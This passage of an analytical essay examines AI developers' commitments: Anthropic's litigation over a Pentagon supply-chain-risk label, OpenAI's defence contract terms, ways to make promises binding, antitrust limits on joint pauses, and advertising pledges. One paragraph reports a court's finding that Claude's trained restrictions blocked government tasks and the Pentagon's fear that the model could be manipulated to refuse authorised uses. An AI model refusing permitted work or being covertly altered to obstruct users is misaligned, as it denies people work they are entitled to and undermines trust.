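| Practical effect | Sets aside the designation under this statute | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar its use in defence work |

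The difference between the statutes explains part of the conflict, because it is harder to describe an American supplier as "an adversary" than as "any person". The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. In Washington, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," the majority wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

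In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In Judge Lin's less alarming account of one such incident, the government's public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

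Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This seems the better reading, because a saboteur hides what the product will do, whereas Anthropic had written its limits into the contract. The Pentagon had some reason for caution, because it would depend on Anthropic for every new version of Claude, but it could test each version before using it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

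On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's case tracker, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The California judgment was still in effect when the Washington court ruled. The government had appealed an earlier, temporary order in the California case in April.

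Anthropic's restrictions worked as contract terms, because the Pentagon had to ask for Anthropic's agreement to delete them. But they did not require the Pentagon to remain a customer, and even Judge Lin accepted that it was free to choose another supplier. Once it did, the restrictions no longer limited what it could do with AI. They had protected Americans from surveillance only as long as the Pentagon wanted Claude, and those Americans had no rights under the contract. Anthropic, meanwhile, suffered heavily for keeping its promise.

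### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27 and published extracts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that OpenAI says the agreement protects, but the contract wording it quotes is narrower on some points.

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | The system won't "independently direct" them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
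| Surveillance | No "mass domestic surveillance" | "Consistent with applicable laws", no intentional use for domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No automated decisions such as "social credit" | No decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities" |

The agreement otherwise allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. The clause on weapons prohibits a use only where a rule requires human control, so it depends on the Pentagon's own policy. The January 2023 directive it cites requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

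OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes won't loosen it. The published wording supports this only weakly. It gives a date for the weapons directive, but only in a sentence about testing. The ban applies where policy "requires" human control, which could easily mean the policy in force at the time. A clause tying the contract to the text of each rule on the date of signing would have removed the ambiguity.

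The surveillance terms are stronger, largely because of an addition that OpenAI announced on March 2. They now prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so "all lawful purposes" would probably have allowed this use. The ban also covers more than mass surveillance, unlike Anthropic's. Because the terms use words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate", they could still allow the Pentagon to gather information about Americans while watching someone else. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies can't use the service without a new agreement.

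OpenAI also has practical controls that Anthropic lacked. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the Pentagon's. It argues that these controls let it verify compliance and rule out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device itself. Being able to verify compliance is an advantage, since a weaker clause that a supplier can monitor may protect people better than a strict one it can't. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a connected weapon, so the argument about autonomous weapons depends on what the filters block and whether OpenAI keeps them in place.

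OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but that would do little for someone the Pentagon has already watched. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI would also have to consider how the government might respond to that.

### The case against binding early

A company that binds itself early has to guess what will matter later. If OpenAI's founders had irrevocably promised in 2015 to publish every model, instead of only "when applicable", the company would now have to release systems that can help people carry out cyberattacks. A strict promise to delete every chat immediately would have stopped Anthropic from looking for attacks that show up only across many requests.

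In a well-known example from charity law, Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, California. The shares soon rose to more than $250 million, and Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer places nearby. In 1986 the court refused, because spending the money in Marin had not become impossible or impractical. The restriction worked as intended, though many people thought the result was absurd.

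A rigid duty can also shift effort towards the wrong risk. Staff who must run an outdated test before every release have less time to design a better one. And companies that can never revise a promise have reason to keep it vague, just as companies that fear lawsuits do.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning decision-maker can do better with a fixed rule than by deciding case by case. In one of their examples, a government wants people not to build on a flood plain and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist. An AI developer's promise to pause has the same weakness. Rivals, employees and investors expect the company to reconsider when the pause becomes expensive, so the promise does little to change their behaviour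 beforehand.

Flexibility matters most where a company is guessing about technology, for instance when it chooses a test for dangerous abilities. A promise to stop at a particular test score therefore probably shouldn't be strict from the start. A promise not to train on private conversations without asking can be, because no discovery about AI is likely to show that the company should have done it. Rigidity matters most for promises like this, where the company can already foresee that it will be tempted.

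### Ways to keep a strict promise workable

A developer could bind itself to a procedure and leave the outcome open. It might promise to publish its test results, have an outsider review them and wait 60 days before weakening a safeguard. Such duties remain sensible over time because they don't depend on what the tests measure. However, a developer could follow every step and then do what it had planned all along. American environmental law has the same limit. It requires agencies to study the effects of a project before approving it, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the statute forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The waiting period is the most useful part, since it gives employees, customers and officials time to object while the old rule still applies.

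An expiry date lets a company make a strict promise without having to predict the distant future. But opponents of an expiring rule can let it lapse instead of having to repeal it. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A developer could likewise wait for its promise to run out, perhaps just as competition became most intense. It would be safer for the promise to continue unless the company published reasons for ending it and an outside body agreed. A promise to provide something also needs interim deadlines. OpenAI's pledge of computing power over four years would have been far easier to check if it had set a minimum for each year.

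Requiring outside consent is the strongest of these protections, since the company can still change the commitment, but not only for its own convenience. How well this works depends on whose consent is required. A regulator's politics may change, as the FTC's did over Rytr, and a private party may demand payment for agreeing. A company also can't negotiate with thousands of users one by one.

American law generally requires companies that sell bonds to the public to appoint a trustee to act for their scattered bondholders. The bond contract usually lets a majority of bondholders approve most changes, but under a 1939 statute the majority can't take away an individual's right to be paid. An AI developer could similarly appoint a trustee to approve updates to definitions and tests on its users' behalf, while each user kept a veto over training on their own past conversations. The dispute with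 the Pentagon suggests that requiring consent works for changes that can wait a few weeks, but much less well for urgent exceptions.

Finally, a developer could make its duty depend on what its rivals do. This addresses the objection that a careful company will fall behind. But if each company waits for the others, none will act, and a single reckless competitor can release all the others from their duty. Anthropic's present promises to delay have that weakness. The Paris climate agreement used a better condition. It took effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined, which happened within a year, and it didn't lapse whenever one country failed to comply. Developers could agree that a pause begins when companies with most of the world's advanced computing power have signed. They would still need a way to check one another's compliance,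 and legal advice on competition law.

### Does competition law allow a joint pause?

Competition law mainly targets agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model because of its rivals' conduct is usually safe. Announcing publicly that the delay depends on that conduct carries a small risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, of using an investor call to invite its only major rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. A developer that published a safety condition would be in a much better position than Valassis, especially if it named the safeguards it wanted and did not discuss prices or customers.

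An explicit agreement to delay releases is legally riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. American courts usually weigh a joint safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they don't accept every benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said a restraint can't be justified by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended a joint pause by calling the race between them dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would do better to agree on a specific safeguard, such as a security standard, and leave each company free to release a model once it meets the standard.

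European competition law leaves more room to consider public benefits. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, because buyers and the environment would gain. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Under this approach, an agreement to make AI safer has a fair chance of approval, but an agreement among developers not to exceed a modest safety standard would be illegal.

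Even a lawful agreement can attract an investigation. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government planned to require, and the Justice Department opened a competition inquiry. It closed the case in February 2020 without action. A company with less money or patience might have withdrawn from the agreement.

Governments can remove most of the risk by requiring the pause themselves or sponsoring the agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also gives companies a defence under competition law when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Without government sponsorship, developers can ask the Justice Department to review their plan in advance. The department would state only its current enforcement intentions, and it normally reserves the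 right to sue later.

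## How should an outsider read a commitment?

AI developers seldom use the legal forms that make a commitment hard to withdraw, so an outsider usually has to judge a statement that the company can change alone. It helps to read such a statement in a fixed order:

1. Find the governing text.
2. Work out who is promising what, and to whom.
3. Mark the verb, the scope, the definitions, and any trigger or exception.
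4. Read the amendment clause and look for changes since publication.
5. Ask who could detect a breach and who could enforce the promise.
6. Estimate what breaking the promise would cost the company.

Two statements about advertising from early 2026 are a good test of this procedure. On January 16, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's Free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan, and published five principles for them. In February, Anthropic promised in a post, *Claude is a space to think*, that its chatbot would carry no ads.

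### The governing text and the parties

Neither company put its statement in a contract. OpenAI's agreement with individual American users is its *Terms of Use*, in force since January 1, 2026, which don't mention ads in ChatGPT. Together with any terms for particular services, which a reader should also check, these terms make up the entire agreement. They expressly exclude the privacy policy. A user who sued for breach of contract over the advertising principles would have trouble showing that the principles were ever part of the agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* recorded the same text on October 5 and October 21. By October 21, OpenAI offered ads in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

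Advertisers do have a contract about these ads, OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on November 10. It includes a clause on whether it or the main advertising terms take precedence.

Anthropic doesn't mention its consumer terms in its post. Unless those terms contain their own promise about ads, a Claude user is in much the same position as a ChatGPT user. Anthropic also makes the promise to "our users". A company that builds a chatbot on Claude has users of its own, and the promise probably doesn't stop it from showing them ads.

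### Verbs, scope and definitions

| Wording | Kind of statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" | Statement of practice | What happens later |
| OpenAI: "we never sell your data to advertisers" | Statement of practice that most people would read as a promise | Sharing data without selling it |
| OpenAI: "We'll always offer a way to not see ads" | Commitment | The price, or the limits on a free version |
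| OpenAI: Plus, Pro and business plans "will not include ads" | Commitment | How long it lasts |
| Anthropic: "Claude will remain ad-free" | Commitment with an exception | When Anthropic may "revisit this approach" |
| Anthropic: "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" | Statement of practice, introduced by "Today" | Later practice, though Anthropic would "like to preserve" this |

A reader who stopped at the first row would underrate OpenAI's position. When OpenAI began showing ads on February 9, it listed in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) what "will always remain true", including that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". That is a fairly strong commitment about the future. The promise on the same list of a way to avoid ads is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI mentioned only "a paid tier that's ad-free". It could put ads in Plus and still keep that promise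 if Pro had none, although it would be going back on its separate statement about Plus.

Several of OpenAI's ad protections applied "during our test", and the company decides when a test is over. These protections included not showing ads to accounts that it knew or predicted belonged to people under 18, and keeping ads away from topics such as health and politics. OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states both protections without that limit but still calls the programme a test in places. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, a large amount for a test.

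Anthropic's promise is broad within its own product. It rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not request. But Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, and it doesn't say whether it could take a commission from the shop. A commission would give Anthropic a reason to prefer one shop to another, even though it is not clearly an advertisement. Anthropic's design principle is that users, not advertisers, "should" initiate dealings with third parties. This would limit when a shop could appear in a chat, but it doesn't settle whether the shop could pay Anthropic.

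Anthropic's post includes an exception under which, if the company needs to revisit "this approach", it will "be transparent about our reasons". Anthropic decides whether that need exists and sets no notice period, so it could publish its reasons on the day the first ad appeared. A careful reader should assume the exception covers the promise not to run ads. The sentence follows a passage about cheaper subscriptions and free access, so "this approach" might mean only how Anthropic pays for wider access, but paying for it without ads is part of that approach.

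### What has changed since

OpenAI's principles have no amendment clause. Under its *Terms of Use*, the company gives at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm users, but it could replace the principles without owing notice under that clause. In January it said it would "refine how ads show up over time", and it has done so in several ways.

| Subject | January or February 2026 | October 2026 |
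|---|---|---|
| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults in the United States | Also people who haven't logged in, and users in many more countries |
| Which ad comes first | The one most relevant to the chat | Relevance and advertisers' bids both count |
| Where ads appear | Below answers | Also, in a test, while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Ways to avoid ads | A paid plan, or fewer free messages | The same, with some tools unavailable on the free version |

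None of these changes clearly breaks a principle, because the earlier texts described how OpenAI would begin. But they do affect how much protection the principles give. For example, OpenAI can't use account information to check the age of people who haven't logged in, so it relies on choosing ads for them that suit all audiences.

How much a commitment covers can depend on a definition nobody wrote down. OpenAI said in January that people might soon be able to question an ad directly. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business sponsors and that people can talk to after clicking an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI's principle on independence covers "the answers ChatGPT gives you". If a sponsored agent doesn't count as ChatGPT, its replies can favour the sponsor without contradicting the principle.

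The most significant change concerned data. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* quotes an earlier privacy policy that ruled out selling personal data, sharing it for certain kinds of advertising and using it for "targeted advertising", as state privacy laws define these terms. Infinity Compliance argued that this should have made advertising untenable. That seems too broad, because those laws mainly concern tracking people across different companies' sites and apps. They might not cover an ad that OpenAI chooses based on a ChatGPT conversation.

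However, OpenAI said in its policy of April 30, 2026 that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners to target ads elsewhere (PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, 2026). A spokesperson said it does not share conversations but may share "limited identifiers" (eMarketer's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*). On a help page, OpenAI acknowledges that sharing data to promote itself counts as "targeted advertising" under some state laws, and offers an opt-out. OpenAI's January promise never to sell data to advertisers may still be literally true, because here it shares data with partners that help it advertise its own products.

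Anthropic has changed less. In October its post still contained both the promise and the exception. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier, sponsored answers or other advertising product in the October 26 filing.

### Who would notice, and who could act?

Anyone using Claude would notice a sponsored link, so Anthropic could hardly break that part of its promise in secret. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect an advertiser's influence on what a chatbot recommends. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argued that, without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process, users can't check whether answers slightly favor a product.

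OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. Researchers could test this in part by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommendations over many trials. A consistent difference would be suspicious. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a model trained to favour a brand would favour it on both kinds of account. An employee who leaked a document could be the most likely source of proof.

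OpenAI's American terms restrict individual users much as VSCO's do, with an arbitration clause and a low cap on damages. Regulators and state attorneys general are better placed than those users to act on a misleading statement made outside a contract.

Customers who paid because of a specific claim may also have a case. Subscribers to Claude Max, Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, sued over its promise of "5x or 20x more usage". Anthropic replied that it had "never promised" fixed rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. In November a judge let key claims proceed and dismissed others, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. The ruling doesn't establish that the marketing was misleading. The statement "Claude will remain ad-free" is almost as easy to check as a numerical claim, so a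 subscriber who had paid for a year in advance would have a definite complaint if ads appeared in the third month.

### Why a revocable statement can still inform

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such messages can still carry information if the two sides' interests partly overlap. In their standard example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, but the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

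Suppose the number is the strength of a company's plan to stay free of ads, the action is how heavily a customer relies on that plan, and the bias is 0.1. Customers couldn't believe an exact figure, because the company would always exaggerate slightly. But they could believe one of two messages, "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "firm" for anything above. They would then set their reliance at the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A company below 0.3 does better by admitting that its plan is weak, and one above 0.3 does better by calling it firm. Customers therefore learn something, but less than the company knows. If the bias is 0.25 or more, customers can't believe even these two messages and should ignore them.

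A chatbot company has some reason not to exaggerate, since a customer who relies too much on its chatbot may leave angry and tell others. But most companies want more trust than they have earned, and this bias may well be above 0.25. If so, a reader learns more from what the company stands to lose than from what it says.

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a party can gain by limiting its own choices. Others will act on a promise if they can see that breaking it would be impossible or would hurt the party that made it. Schelling pointed out that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because it lets the company make promises that people will accept. Where no court will enforce a promise, a company can still put its reputation or future dealings at risk.

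Anthropic did this with an advertising campaign that mocked ads in AI products and ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026)). One of the commercials was for the Super Bowl, so many more people will remember the slogan than the sentence about revisiting the approach. If Claude ever carries ads, journalists and competitors will replay those commercials, so the campaign makes the promise more credible than the post alone would.

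Employees who feel misled can make a broken commitment more damaging to either company by resigning or speaking to a reporter. Customers can cancel, though a business that has built Claude into its software can't switch as quickly as someone with a monthly subscription. OpenAI's experience suggests that customers may not punish ads as such. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its pilot, though these are the company's own measurements and concern ads that it labels openly. Proof that an advertiser had paid to change an answer would probably do far more damage, since users would have reason to doubt every recommendation.

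The reader should also estimate what keeping the promise costs. Anthropic had revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $46 billion a year at that rate. An advertising business as large as OpenAI's was in August would have added about 2 percent to that revenue. Anthropic is therefore giving up little at present, so its conduct so far is only weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the stock market listing and the company's large financial commitments could test its position. Advertising would become more tempting if subscription sales slowed while the cost of those commitments kept rising.

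### A small yearly risk over five years

A policy that seems unlikely to change this year may still be likely to change while a company holds someone's data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a privacy policy has a 10 percent chance each year of a change that is bad for users. The chance of no such change in one year is 0.9, and over five years it is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.59. The chance of at least one adverse change is therefore

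1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or about 41 percent.

Over ten years it would be 65 percent, and over 30 days less than 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, so four years without a change don't help predict the fifth. That is seldom quite true. Suppose half of all companies are steady, with a 2 percent yearly risk of a change, and half are changeable, with an 18 percent risk. The average risk in the first year is still 10 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen company makes a change within five years falls to about 36 percent. Four years without a change would then be some evidence that a company is steady. The risk could also rise from year to year, for instance if a company came under growing pressure to make a profit.

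This matters for anyone who leaves Claude's training setting on, because Anthropic can then keep their chats for those five years. If a user never deletes a ChatGPT conversation, the terms that cover it could be revised for decades. For example, if a user has turned on personalised ads and memory, OpenAI may use saved memories and recent chats to choose which ads to show. It could now select an ad using a memory saved in 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads.

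The 41 percent is the chance that the policy changes. The chance that a change affects a particular old chat is lower, because a company may exempt existing data, as Anthropic partly did in 2025. Still, when two companies describe the same practice today, the one that deletes chats sooner leaves fewer of them for a later change to affect.

### Two errors to avoid

A reserved right doesn't prove that a company intends to use it, because a cautious company would reserve the right even if it expected never to need it. Some readers treat it as proof anyway. A commenter on MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) noticed Anthropic's sentence about revisiting its ad-free approach and concluded, "so it's coming". The commenter was right that Anthropic had left itself free to change its approach, but the sentence doesn't show that it plans to.

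Proof that a developer intends to use a permission has to come from outside its terms, such as from a product test, a sales team or a contract with advertisers. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), for example, reports that OpenAI's European privacy policy allows ads based on past chats if the user consents. That permission alone doesn't show that OpenAI will run such ads. But OpenAI says on its help page that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area, and "initially" is a fairly clear hint that it expects to offer them later.

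The opposite error is to treat good conduct as a promise. Claude has never shown an ad, and nobody has shown that an advertiser changed one of ChatGPT's answers. Both facts can help someone choose a chatbot today, and a long record of restraint is better evidence than a short one. But good conduct doesn't oblige either company to continue it. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance stayed on its website for nearly seven years before Google deleted it without notice.
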